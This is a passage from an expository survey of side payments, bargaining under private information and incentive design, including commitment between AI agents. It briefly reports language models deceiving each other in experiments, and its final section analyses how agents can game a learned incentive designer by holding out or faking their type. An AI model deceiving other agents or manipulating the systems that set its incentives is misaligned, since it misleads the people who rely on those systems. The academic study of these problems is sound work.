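Jackson and Wilkie measure the temptation with a player's solo payoff, the most that the player could get if it alone could make promises. If the altered game has several equilibria, they use the one that is worst for that player. In the public goods game, A could promise B slightly more than 1 for contributing and contribute nothing itself. B would contribute, and A would get almost 3. The solo payoff is therefore 3 for each player.

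They prove that in a two-player game, an outcome can result from fixed promises and actions in equilibrium only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. This is because A can cancel any promise B makes by promising to pay the same amount back in the same circumstances. A can then add whatever promise it would have made alone. In the public goods game, the players would need 6 between them to satisfy both, but they can earn at most 4. (The exact test is slightly stricter, because the promises that hold an outcome in place can themselves give a player more to gain by deviating.)

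Some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma pass the test. In the public goods game, the first contribution raises welfare by 3 and the second by only 1, so each player wants to capture the 3 by paying the other to go first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, however, each act of cooperation raises welfare by 1 whatever the other player does. A player acting alone could pay the other just over 1 to cooperate, defect itself, and end up with almost −1. The two players' solo payoffs add up to −2, which equals the welfare from mutual cooperation, so cooperation is just possible. Each player can promise to pay the other 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. But these promises leave both players indifferent between their actions, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

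In the kind of example Coase used, a steel mill harms a laundry but the laundry does not affect the mill. The laundry can pay the mill to cut its output, and Jackson and Wilkie confirm that the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. The difficulty arises when each player's actions affect the other.

Side payments can even prevent an efficient outcome that the players would have reached without them. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the best equilibrium gives both players 2, but two other outcomes each give 3 to one player and nothing to the other. Both solo payoffs are 3, which is more than the 2 each player gets in the efficient equilibrium, so that equilibrium disappears once the players can make promises.

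Outsiders may benefit when side payments fail. Two sellers who compete on price can keep prices at the monopoly level if each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts that rival. In a standard model where sellers choose quantities, each could on its own secure at least 80 per cent of the monopoly profit, so they can't sustain an agreement to share it, and their customers benefit.

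### A promise that A never has to keep

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* uses a version of Chicken to show how a promise can serve as a threat. Player A promises to pay player B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight.

| | Original payoffs: A, B | After A's promise: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A swerves, B goes straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| A goes straight, B swerves | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
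| Both go straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest when A swerves and B goes straight. A's promise to pay B 20 makes swerving so risky for A that going straight becomes A's dominant action. B then has to swerve. A gets 2 instead of 1, B gets 0 instead of 2, and A never pays the 20.

### Three or more players

In a two-player game, B could cancel A's promise by promising 20 back, if B anticipated it. Cancelling costs much more with three players. Suppose A promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if A takes a certain action. To free A from this commitment, B would have to promise A 2M, although A has promised B only M.

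Players in larger groups can therefore commit to their part in an efficient plan. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game can be an equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party with no stake in the game, who in effect holds their deposits.

This result does not guarantee that the group will improve on its original outcome, because every Nash equilibrium of the original game also survives, including the bad ones. It also assumes that players deviate one at a time. If all but one of them act together, they can undo the remaining player's promises, much as one player can in a two-player game.

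### The right to void promises

One remedy is to let players reject the promises before they take effect. After everyone has announced their promises, each player votes to keep or void them. A single vote to void cancels them all, and everyone plays the original game.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* illustrates this with a game in which each player chooses X or Y.

| | B plays X | B plays Y |
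|---|---|---|
| **A plays X** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **A plays Y** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

X is dominant for B, so both play X and get 0. If A compensated B, they could both play Y and earn 7 in total. But if A is going to play Y anyway, B gets only −2 by playing X. A therefore has no reason to pay B more than 1 unit, which raises B's payoff from playing Y from −3 to −2. That leaves B worse off than the 0 it would get without payments.

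With a right to void, A can promise to pay 6 if both play Y, which gives A 4 and B 3. If A makes this promise, both vote to keep it and play Y. If A promises anything else, both vote to void it and play X, so A would get 0 by offering less. The same construction works in any finite game and can produce any division of the maximum welfare that leaves every player better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

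However, the players must be able to cancel each other's binding promises, which *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* considers unrealistic in most cases. For example, a government that has publicly committed to a subsidy may not need the recipient's permission to pay it.

### Small promises over many rounds

The paper's main proposal achieves almost the same result without a right to void. Players make their promises over many rounds, and in each round a player can increase what it will pay for any outcome by at most a small fixed amount. It can promise the increase to another player or promise to destroy it. After each round, everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

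In the X and Y game, suppose the limit is 1 unit per round. A adds 1 unit to its promise in each of six rounds, so the payoffs when both play Y change as follows:

(10, −3) → (9, −2) → (8, −1) → (7, 0) → (6, 1) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

The players then stop and both play Y. If either departs from this plan, they stop at once and both play X. This punishment is credible because both playing X is still an equilibrium. Switching alone from X to Y would lower a player's payoff by 2, and nobody can offset a loss that large in one round. A promise of 20, like the one in Chicken, would exceed the limit. The paper compares the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is ever exposed to a sudden attack.

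The theorem covers any finite game with a "non-degenerate" Nash equilibrium, which roughly means one that shifts only slightly when payoffs change slightly. For any division of the maximum welfare that gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the staged process produces exactly that division if the limit per round is small enough.

Most equilibria meet the condition, but one example shows what can happen when they don't. Two players, A and B, are in an equilibrium that gives each of them 5, and another outcome would give each of them 6. In the equilibrium, A is indifferent between its current action and another one. A can therefore break this tie with a tiny promise in the first round, end the process, and force an outcome that gives A 9 and B 2. If the equilibrium had given each player 5.5, A would have lost by switching, and small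 enough steps would have been safe.

Players can also use this process when they have no way to pay one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could commit, a little at a time, to destroying slightly more than 1 unit of its own reward if it defects against a cooperator. Cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, and nobody has to destroy anything. This version can reach any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But sometimes the outcome with the highest welfare leaves one player worse off, and the players can't reach it without compensating that player.

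The number of rounds is inversely proportional to the limit. The proof shows that some limit is small enough but gives no practical way to calculate it. It also shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. Players may not find the right sequence of promises, or may disagree about how to divide the gain. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* suggests agreeing on a default, such as an equal split, and argues that bad equilibria cannot be much worse than the original one because any player can stop after the first round. The paper acknowledges that none of this guarantees an efficient outcome.

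### Conditional offers

Players can also protect themselves by making each offer conditional on a promise in return. Goranko and Turrini (2013), in *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers*, illustrate this with a couple choosing between ballet and soccer. If both go to the ballet, she gets 5 and he gets 3. If both go to soccer, she gets 3 and he gets 5. He could promise her 2 for choosing soccer, but then she would get 5 and he would get 3, and she would have no reason to return any of it. So he offers 2 on condition that she promises him 1. If she accepts, they go to soccer and get 4 each. If she refuses, neither promise takes effect.

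In their model, the players take turns making such offers for as long as they like. If delay doesn't reduce their payoffs and each player sticks to a fixed minimum it will accept, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient. If the players were about to settle for less than the maximum, one could propose something better for both, and the other would accept.

This reasoning fails without fixed minimums. In one example, the players could earn 7 together but settle for 3 each. If A proposes anything else, B holds out for 5 and leaves A with 2. If B turns down the 3, A does the same to B. So neither suggests 3.5 each, although both would prefer it.

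Delay usually reduces the players' payoffs, which makes the division fairer. If each round of delay reduces payoffs by 10 per cent, and nobody can withdraw an accepted offer or walk out, the players agree at once. The first proposer gets about 53 per cent of the total and the other player about 47 per cent. The split is more even than with a single proposer because a player that refuses can make a counter-offer. But Goranko and Turrini's result still relies on both players keeping to fixed minimums, and it covers only two players.

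*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns promising side payments have more equilibria that are efficient in a certain sense than players who announce their promises simultaneously, even when the promises are unconditional. Jackson and Wilkie had doubted that timing mattered much, as long as each player could respond to the other's promises.

### Payments for keeping to a plan

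Another way to prevent manipulation is to restrict what a payment can depend on. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a player pays another only if the recipient keeps to an agreed plan, and the payment doesn't depend on what anyone else does. This rules out promises like the ones in the public goods and Chicken examples, where a player pays extra because of its own action.

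They illustrate the scheme with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. A player who defects against a cooperator would gain 0.4 from the game but lose the 0.4 payment, so it has no reason to defect. A cooperator whose partner defected would lose 0.6, so paying 0.4 to prevent this is worthwhile.

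Liu and colleagues prove that such payments can support the highest welfare in any game made up of separate two-player interactions, such as a network of firms that each trade with their neighbours. However, their equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one decision at a time. No player gains by just withdrawing a payment or just abandoning the plan, but a player might gain by doing both.

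| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In this game, no set of payments is safe against both moves together. B has to pay A at least 0.4, or A will defect. But B can always get at least 0.5 by withdrawing its payment and defecting, so it will accept a net loss of at most 0.1. A would therefore have to pay B at least 0.3 in return. But if A stopped paying, B could lower A's payoff by at most 0.2, so A won't pay more than 0.2.

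To close this gap, Liu and colleagues add a mediator that offers each player a binding package of payments and actions, which the player must accept or decline as a whole. With this mediator, players can achieve the highest possible welfare in any finite game, and the payments still sum to zero. But the mediator has to control actions as well as payments. The proof also assumes that if a player declined, the others would hold it to the worst payoff they could impose, even if doing so lowered their own payoffs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this threat may not be credible, so the result is weaker than a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

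They also tested learning programs in randomly generated networks of two-player games. Payments raised welfare and brought the programs closer to equilibrium, and with 256 players they added only about 5 per cent to the running time. But a built-in rule, rather than the programs, set the size of the payments. Each program had to pay its partner the full loss that the partner could have caused it. Under this rule, two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma above would pay each other 0.6, when 0.4 would be enough. A selfish player would try to pay less, which leads to the problem that Jackson and Wilkie describe.

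### Consent and the number of proposers

This is consistent with the theorem that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare when a single player proposes contracts. In that game, A's promise of 20 in Chicken would need B's signature, and B would refuse to sign if it expected to get 2 without the promise. B also couldn't respond to A's contract with a promise of its own. Because a refusal always restores the original game, A can't use a contract to weaken B's position.

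Letting a second agent propose contracts can bring the inefficiency back, even if every contract still needs everyone's consent. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that an agent may propose a contract to change the situation in which another agent will later make an offer. If this improves the first agent's outside option, that agent can demand more for signing the second contract. Agents then have a reason to improve their bargaining positions at the group's expense, so Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that a designer who lets several agents propose cannot count on the best joint outcome. For a fairer division, they suggest limiting how much a contract can transfer, though this may reduce welfare.

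When two players settle all their contracts before a single game, the outcome can be efficient even if both propose contracts. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) let every player propose contracts, which can include penalties as well as rewards, and then let each player decide which to sign. With two players, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is efficient, so requiring a signature solves the problem that Jackson and Wilkie found in two-player games.

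With more than two players, the results are almost the reverse of Jackson and Wilkie's. If players can stay out of the negotiations, all of these equilibria are inefficient in some games. This usually happens with public goods, because players are tempted to stay out, as they are with sharing agreements. Making the contract void unless everyone signs works only if the willing players don't then make a smaller agreement among themselves, which they would often want to do.

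Ellingsen and Paltseva propose changing who owns what. A player can free-ride on an agreement only if it has the right to act as it likes without joining. For example, if the apple field in Cleanup belonged to the group, the members could keep out anyone who refused to help pay for cleaning the river.

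## What private information makes impossible

Jackson and Wilkie showed that side payments can fail even when every player knows every payoff, and players usually know less than that. Suppose A can clean a river and B would benefit, but only A knows what the cleaning would cost it (c) and only B knows what clean water is worth to it (v). A side payment then amounts to B buying the cleaning from A. A has a reason to overstate c and B has a reason to understate v, so they may miss a deal that would have benefited both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can avoid such losses unless an outsider puts in money.

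### What an ideal deal would require

A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what the players say or do into a decision about cleaning and a payment. An ideal one would meet four conditions:

- efficiency: A cleans whenever v is greater than c, and not otherwise;
- incentive compatibility: each player does best on average by reporting its true number, if it expects the other to be honest;
- voluntary participation: no player that knows its own number, but not the other's, expects to do worse by joining than by staying out;
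- budget balance: A receives exactly what B pays.

By the revelation principle, requiring honest reports does not rule out any equilibrium outcome of bargaining, even when players bluff. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both players for their numbers in private, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Lying to the coordinator would be the same as playing the original game as if one had a different number, and in equilibrium nobody gains by doing that. So if no honest mechanism meets the other three conditions, no bargaining game can meet them in equilibrium either.

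The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game of this kind. Both players name a price, and if B's is higher, they trade at the average price. Suppose c and v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, A asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, A asks for about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. A coordinator would get the same results from honest reports by having A clean only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and having B pay A (v + c + 0.5)/3 when A cleans.

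### Why honesty costs more than the deal is worth

Suppose a mechanism has A clean whenever v is greater than c. With c spread evenly between 0 and 1, B gets clean water with probability v. If B's value were slightly higher than v, it could pretend that it was v and get the same deals at the same prices, each worth slightly more to it. To keep B honest, the mechanism has to leave it at least this much extra. B's expected payoff must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of a deal, which is v itself. If B gets nothing when v is 0, it must get v²/2, or 1/6 on average. By the same reasoning, A must get (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6, so together they must get 1/3 on average.

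Cleaning creates an expected gain of only 1/6, because its value exceeds its cost half the time, and by 1/3 on average when it does. This leaves the mechanism short by another 1/6.

For other distributions, let F_A(t) be the probability that A's cost is below t and F_B(t) the probability that B's value is. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the smallest subsidy that makes full efficiency possible is

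∫ F_A(t) · (1 − F_B(t)) dt

where t runs from B's lowest possible value to A's highest possible cost. The subsidy is positive whenever the two ranges overlap. If they don't, because the cost is always below 0.4 and the value always above 0.6, say, a fixed price of 0.5 works every time.

The theorem also assumes that the players care only about their average payoffs, that c and v are independent, and that every number in each range has some chance of occurring. The theorem can fail without the last assumption. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the cost is 1 or 4 and the value is 0 or 3, each with equal probability. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and a fixed price of 2 always secures it. If every cost between 1 and 4 and every value between 0 and 3 also has a slight chance of occurring, no mechanism is fully efficient, although a price of 2 still captures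 nearly all of the gain.

Having only a few possible values and costs doesn't always help, though. *Can Withholding or Damage Improve Welfare in Bilateral Trade Mechanisms?* (Manea and Maskin, 2020) gives an example where B's value is 1 or 4 and A's cost is 3 or some number below 1. When the lower cost is 0.5, the best mechanism has A clean for the low-value B only 80 per cent of the time, which loses 2 per cent of the possible gain.

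### How large the loss is

When c and v are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best mechanism has A clean only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson's game does this, so no other bargaining procedure would serve the players better.

| Rule | Chance that A cleans | Expected gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleans whenever v exceeds c (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
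| A cleans if v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2, which either may refuse | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| One player makes a final offer | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

The players miss almost half of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because they miss the deals that are worth least.

A buyer and seller can lose more of the possible gain from trade under less favourable distributions. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best mechanism always secures at least half of that gain, and in some cases barely more than half. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 32 and 74 per cent. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the one-half guarantee to markets in which many buyers and sellers pair up.

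To find the best mechanism, however, a designer has to know how likely each cost and value is. A fixed price requires less knowledge, because honesty is then each player's best choice whatever the other reports. But Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) proved in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that mechanisms with this property cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gain, however small, even if they use randomness and destroy part of what B pays. Destroying money can greatly improve such mechanisms in particular cases, but Manea and Maskin showed that it never helps when honesty only has to be a player's best choice if the other is expected to be honest too.

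### Giving up one of the conditions

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, gives up budget balance. If A cleans, B pays the cost that A reported, and A receives the value that B reported. A player's own report affects whether the deal goes ahead but not the price that player pays or receives, so honesty is best whatever the other player does. With c at 0.4 and v at 0.7, B pays 0.4, A receives 0.7, and an outsider adds 0.3. As Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018) note in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, the outsider always has to add v − c, the full gain from the deal. The players receive that money, so it isn't wasted, but they could easily collude to get more. If A always reports 0 and B always reports 1, B pays nothing and A collects 1 from the outsider.

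The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet kept the budget balanced by using averages. Under their mechanism, each player receives the average effect of its report on the other player, calculated over all the numbers that the other might have, and the other player funds this payment. In the river example, one version has B pay A

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not A cleans. Honest reporting is then best on average and A cleans exactly when it should. But B's expected payoff is v²/2 − 1/12, so it expects to lose if its value is below about 0.41. A expects to lose if its cost is above about 0.59. If they already know their numbers, such players will refuse to join.

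Before learning its number, though, each player expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign. Two firms could therefore reach full efficiency by signing before their software agents know what any job will cost or be worth, provided neither can back out later.

Another remedy is to change the initial ownership. Suppose A and B bargain over the sole right to pick apples in an orchard, and each privately values that right at somewhere between 0 and 1. If A owns it, full efficiency again needs a subsidy of 1/6. If each owns half, an efficient mechanism can satisfy both players with 1/12 left over. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer discovered this effect in 1987. A sole owner can only sell, so it always has a reason to overstate the right's value, whereas a half-owner may end up buying or selling, so misstating the value in either direction can backfire. The remedy is harder to apply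 to labour, because B can hardly own half of A's effort.

Ownership has more complicated effects when a deal covers two assets. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) assume that each player privately knows how much it values each asset on its own and the two together. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less. The table shows whether full efficiency is possible for at least some distributions of values.

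| | One player owns both assets | Each player owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Substitutes | Possible | Impossible |

If two firms each own one of two patents that are far more useful together, either firm can pay the other more than the other's patent could ever be worth alone and still profit. The result for substitutes with a single owner is narrower because it relies on assets that can be a burden, such as patents with maintenance fees, so the owner may be glad to get rid of one. When the two assets are identical, full efficiency is possible for some distributions if each player owns one, but never if one player owns both.

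### Honesty whatever the others report

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism keeps players honest only if they expect each other to be honest and the designer's averages are correct. VCG keeps them honest without either assumption. In 1977, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, in general, no mechanism can do this while also being efficient and balancing its budget, even if players must take part.

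The river example shows why. To cover the VCG deficit, the mechanism could charge both players a fee. A's fee can depend only on B's report and B's only on A's, since otherwise a player could lower its own fee by lying. Let f(v) be A's fee and g(c) be B's. The deficit is 1 when v is 1 and c is 0, and it is 0 for the other combinations of 0 and 1, so the fees have to satisfy

- f(1) + g(0) = 1 and f(0) + g(1) = 0;
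- f(1) + g(1) = 0 and f(0) + g(0) = 0.

The same four fees would have to add up to 1 on the first line and 0 on the second, so no such fees exist.

Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, restores efficiency and budget balance by requiring, instead of honesty, that no group of players can gain by changing its votes and payments together. In one example, five players choose between a default worth 4, 1, 3, 2 and 3 to them, respectively, and an alternative worth 2, 1, 2, 1 and 11. The alternative passes only if all five vote for it. The fifth player promises to pay 2 to the first player and 1 each to the third and fourth if it passes, and all five then vote for it. Kavner gives a fast procedure for finding such payments in any vote that requires unanimity.

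But the procedure takes everyone's payoffs as given. If the first player alone knew how much it valued the default, it could report 6 instead of 4 and demand a payment of 4. The fifth player would have reason to pay, because it would still end up with 5, more than the 3 it gets from the default. Kavner presents the result as an alternative to Green and Laffont's notion of honesty rather than a way around their theorem. The procedure solves the problem of groups that renegotiate, but it still depends on someone finding out what the players want.

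### Why large groups can fail completely

Two players can always secure at least half of the possible gain, but a large group that needs everyone's consent may secure almost nothing. Suppose each agent's value for a clean river is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and cleaning costs 0.2 per agent. In a large group, a clean river is then worth about two and a half times what it costs. An agent that values it at 0 will not agree to pay anything. An agent that values it at 0.9 can claim to value it at 0, and among a thousand others, its claim will almost never change whether the cleaning goes ahead, so no mechanism can charge it much more than the agent with a value of 0. As the group grows, the amount each agent can be made to contribute shrinks towards zero, while the cost per agent stays at 0.2.

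Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree and values are private and independent, the probability that a group goes ahead with a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows, under very mild conditions. They also give an example in which everybody knows that the project is worthwhile and it still doesn't go ahead.

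The group can do better if it can exclude agents that don't pay. In the river example, it could charge 0.28 for access to the apples. About 72 per cent of agents would pay, which raises just over 0.2 per agent and covers the cleaning. The other 28 per cent would go without, even though letting them in would cost nothing. This strengthens the case for Ellingsen and Paltseva's proposal to give the group ownership of whatever it has to maintain.

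### Consequences for contracts and planners

Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem that a single proposer always chooses a welfare-maximising contract depends on the proposer knowing what the others will accept. If B proposes a price for cleaning without knowing A's cost, its best offer is half of its own value. If B's value v is 0.6, it offers 0.3 and loses the deal when A's cost is 0.4. A higher offer would win more deals, but B would also pay more when A would have cleaned for 0.3. The proposer no longer keeps every extra unit of welfare, so it no longer has a reason to maximise the total. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) shows that, with two players, choosing the proposer at random always secures at least 1/3.147 of the possible gain, or about 32 per cent.

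Setting prices in advance works less well when a contract offers a choice of jobs. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim considered two players with M possible deals at fixed prices, each of which either player may refuse. If honest reporting must be each player's best strategy whatever the other reports, no mechanism can guarantee more than 1/M of the best gain available at those prices, or 10 per cent with ten possible cleaning jobs. Picking one of the M deals at random and letting the players accept or refuse it achieves this guarantee.

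A planner that can compel players to take part can use d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments to reach full efficiency without outside money. This is an advantage over voluntary contracts, but some players will know from the start that they can expect to lose. The planner also needs good estimates of how costs and values are distributed. A planner with money to spend can use VCG without those estimates, but players may then collude.

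Private information can also make good incentives hard to compute. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) considers a leader that commits to a strategy and to payments before a follower responds. The leader can find its best commitment efficiently when both players' payoffs are known, but the problem becomes NP-hard when the follower's preferences are private, so no known method is fast in all large cases.

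### Agents that can prove what they know

All of these results assume that players can lie about their numbers. A computer program might be able to prove its number by letting others inspect its code, in which case nobody would have to pay it to be honest.

However, proof alone can hurt the player that provides it. Suppose A proposes the price. If B has no way to prove its value, it can expect to gain 1/24. If B proves its value, A will ask for that full amount, leaving B with nothing. Staying silent may not help, because A may assume that B's value is 1 and ask for 1. In that equilibrium, B always proves its value and A cleans whenever it should, but A keeps the whole gain of 1/6. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that a player with evidence can be worse off in some equilibria than if it had none.

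Vaguer evidence can be more useful. If A's cost is 0 and it knows nothing about B's value, it asks for 1/2. If B can prove only that its value is below 1/2, A does best to ask for 1/4, so a B with a value of 0.4 gets clean water it would otherwise go without.

A program could also refuse to reveal anything until it has checked how the other program would use the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates why this is needed with two countries about to fight over territory. The second country would like to prove that its army is strong, because a stronger army would let it demand a larger share. But inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The second country therefore keeps them out, and if it is strong but the first country thinks it is probably weak, they go to war.

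In their model, each player submits a program that can read the others' programs. The program reveals its player's private information and follows an agreed plan if the other programs do the same. If a player deviates, the program reveals nothing to that player and punishes it. In the river example, both programs could prove their players' numbers, and if v exceeds c, A would clean and B would pay a price halfway between v and c. This plan is efficient, balances the budget and leaves neither player worse off than staying out. It would not be incentive compatible if players could lie, but the proofs prevent lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome in which each player's expected payoff is at least what the others could hold it to by punishing it.

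Programs that simulate one another before acting could keep doing so forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving each program a small probability of cooperating without checking what the others will do. Eventually a simulation reaches a point where all the programs cooperate unconditionally, which ends the chain of simulations. The drawback is that a dishonest program can occasionally exploit the others.

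Real agents are still far from this ideal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that the AI systems of 2023 could not make such commitments, and that agents trained by different developers might not be able to understand each other's. An agent that shows its code may also reveal the number it wants to keep private. Zhu and colleagues object that revealing source code may be impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

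Secure hardware could solve part of the problem. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes running AI agents in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that are meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing their contents. The chip can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Two agents could reveal their numbers to each other there and delete everything if they failed to agree, so neither could use what it had learned in a later negotiation. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection slows language models by less than 7 per cent. But attackers have extracted information from such environments, for example by measuring how long operations take.

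Even perfect inspection of an agent reveals only what is inside the agent. An owner who values clean water at 0.9 can tell its agent that the value is 0.6, and inspection will then confirm that the agent uses 0.6. With a cost of 0.2 and a price halfway between cost and value, this lie lowers the price from 0.55 to 0.4. The owners then face Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem again, unless someone can check their claims independently. It may be possible to check how much fuel a cleaning robot uses, but it is much harder to check how much an owner values clean water.

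## How agents game a learned incentive designer

Even when nobody can verify an owner's private value, a designer can watch what the owner's agent does. An agent that refuses 0.5 to clean the river but accepts 0.7 appears to have a cost between the two. Many of the planners described above learn this way, adjusting their payments based on how agents respond. But an agent that knows this has a reason to act differently, because its choices affect the designer's later offers to it.

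### Ten rounds of holding out

Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 in each of ten rounds. The designer doesn't know this and starts by offering a bonus of 1. It raises the bonus by 0.5 after each refusal and never lowers it. A short-sighted agent, which accepts whenever it breaks even in the current round, accepts at once and nets 0. An agent that looks ahead can refuse k times and then net 0.5k in each of the remaining rounds, for a total of 0.5k(10 − k).

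| Refusals before accepting | Final bonus | Rounds of work | Agent nets | Designer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The agent does best by refusing five times. The designer then pays 3.5 per round for five rounds of work, or 17.5 in total, instead of 10 for ten rounds. The designer can't detect the trick by studying the agent's choices more carefully, because an agent that refuses 3 and accepts 3.5 as a bluff makes the same choices as one whose cost really is between 3 and 3.5.

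The agent holds out longer the more it values later rounds. It refuses four times if each round's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous round's, and once if each counts for half as much.

People also change their behaviour to influence what they are offered. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed.

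### What it costs to pretend

Holding out can mean giving up profit. In the example, the agent loses nothing by refusing the first time, because it would only have broken even, but by the fifth refusal it gives up a profit of 2 in that round. Araldo and colleagues argue that earlier research made manipulation look too easy by letting agents declare false preferences. In their model, a regulator infers people's preferences from their past choices, so anyone who wants to mislead it must keep choosing things they don't want.

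One simulation used data on how people travel in London. The regulator offered nothing for cycling to people it took for keen cyclists, £0.10 to people who seemed to prefer public transport, and £0.90 to people who seemed to prefer driving. A cyclist could get the larger payments only by leaving the bicycle at home often enough to look like a driver. On average, cyclists did better by being honest, though they would have gained by lying if a false declaration had been enough to get the larger payments.

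Araldo and colleagues also prove that the gain from pretending in round t is at most

R · √((t − 1) · d / 2)

Here R is the difference between what the agent would get under the most and the least generous incentives, and d measures how much a single choice can reveal about which preferences the agent is acting on. If pretending loses the agent at least half of R in each round and d is 0.01, the bound rules out a net gain from pretending during the first 50 rounds, but not after that. The bound is lower when d is small, so a regulator that cannot easily tell people apart is harder to manipulate, though its incentives will suit them less well.

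These results assume that a manipulator picks one false set of preferences and sticks to it. Araldo and colleagues exclude agents that plan ahead using reinforcement learning, arguing that people have limited ability to plan. The results are therefore less reassuring when the agents are programs.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, allow a more flexible manipulator. In their game, a leader announces how it will respond to a follower's action. The best response rule depends on a number that only the follower knows, called its type, which the leader estimates from noisy observations of the follower's actions. If the leader knew the type, it could get its ideal outcome just by letting the follower act selfishly. But the follower would prefer the leader to be wrong. In one version of the game, it wants the leader to believe that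 its type is three times the true value. Its cost per round, apart from a constant, is then

1.44m² + (z − 3ζ)² / 13

where ζ is the true type, z is the leader's estimate, and m is how far the follower departs from the action that is best for it in the current round. Suppose the true type is 1 and the leader averages everything it has seen. If the follower never manipulates, the estimate settles at 1 and the follower's cost is 0.31. If it always departs by 0.1, this adds 0.014 to its cost but moves the estimate to about 1.22, and its total cost falls to 0.26.

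Güçlü and colleagues limit the follower with a manipulation budget C, which caps the sum of its squared departures over the game, apart from a constant factor. They measure the leader's loss by its regret, the total extra cost it bears compared with knowing the type from the start. Over T rounds, the lowest worst-case regret that a learning rule can achieve grows in proportion to

max{log T, min{C, T}}

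Without manipulation, the leader's regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, as is usual when learning from noisy data. If the follower's total manipulation budget, C, stays fixed as T grows, the leader's average loss per round still shrinks towards zero. But if the follower can manipulate by the same amount in every round, C grows in proportion to T, and the leader may keep losing a constant amount per round however it learns. A follower also gains more by imitating a similar type when the leader is better at telling the two types apart.

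A simple learning rule achieves this rate without needing the budget as an input. It averages the follower's past actions after correcting for the effect of the leader's own estimates. But the theorem covers only one family of games and fixes the form of the leader's incentive rule, so it doesn't show whether a different incentive rule would be harder to manipulate.

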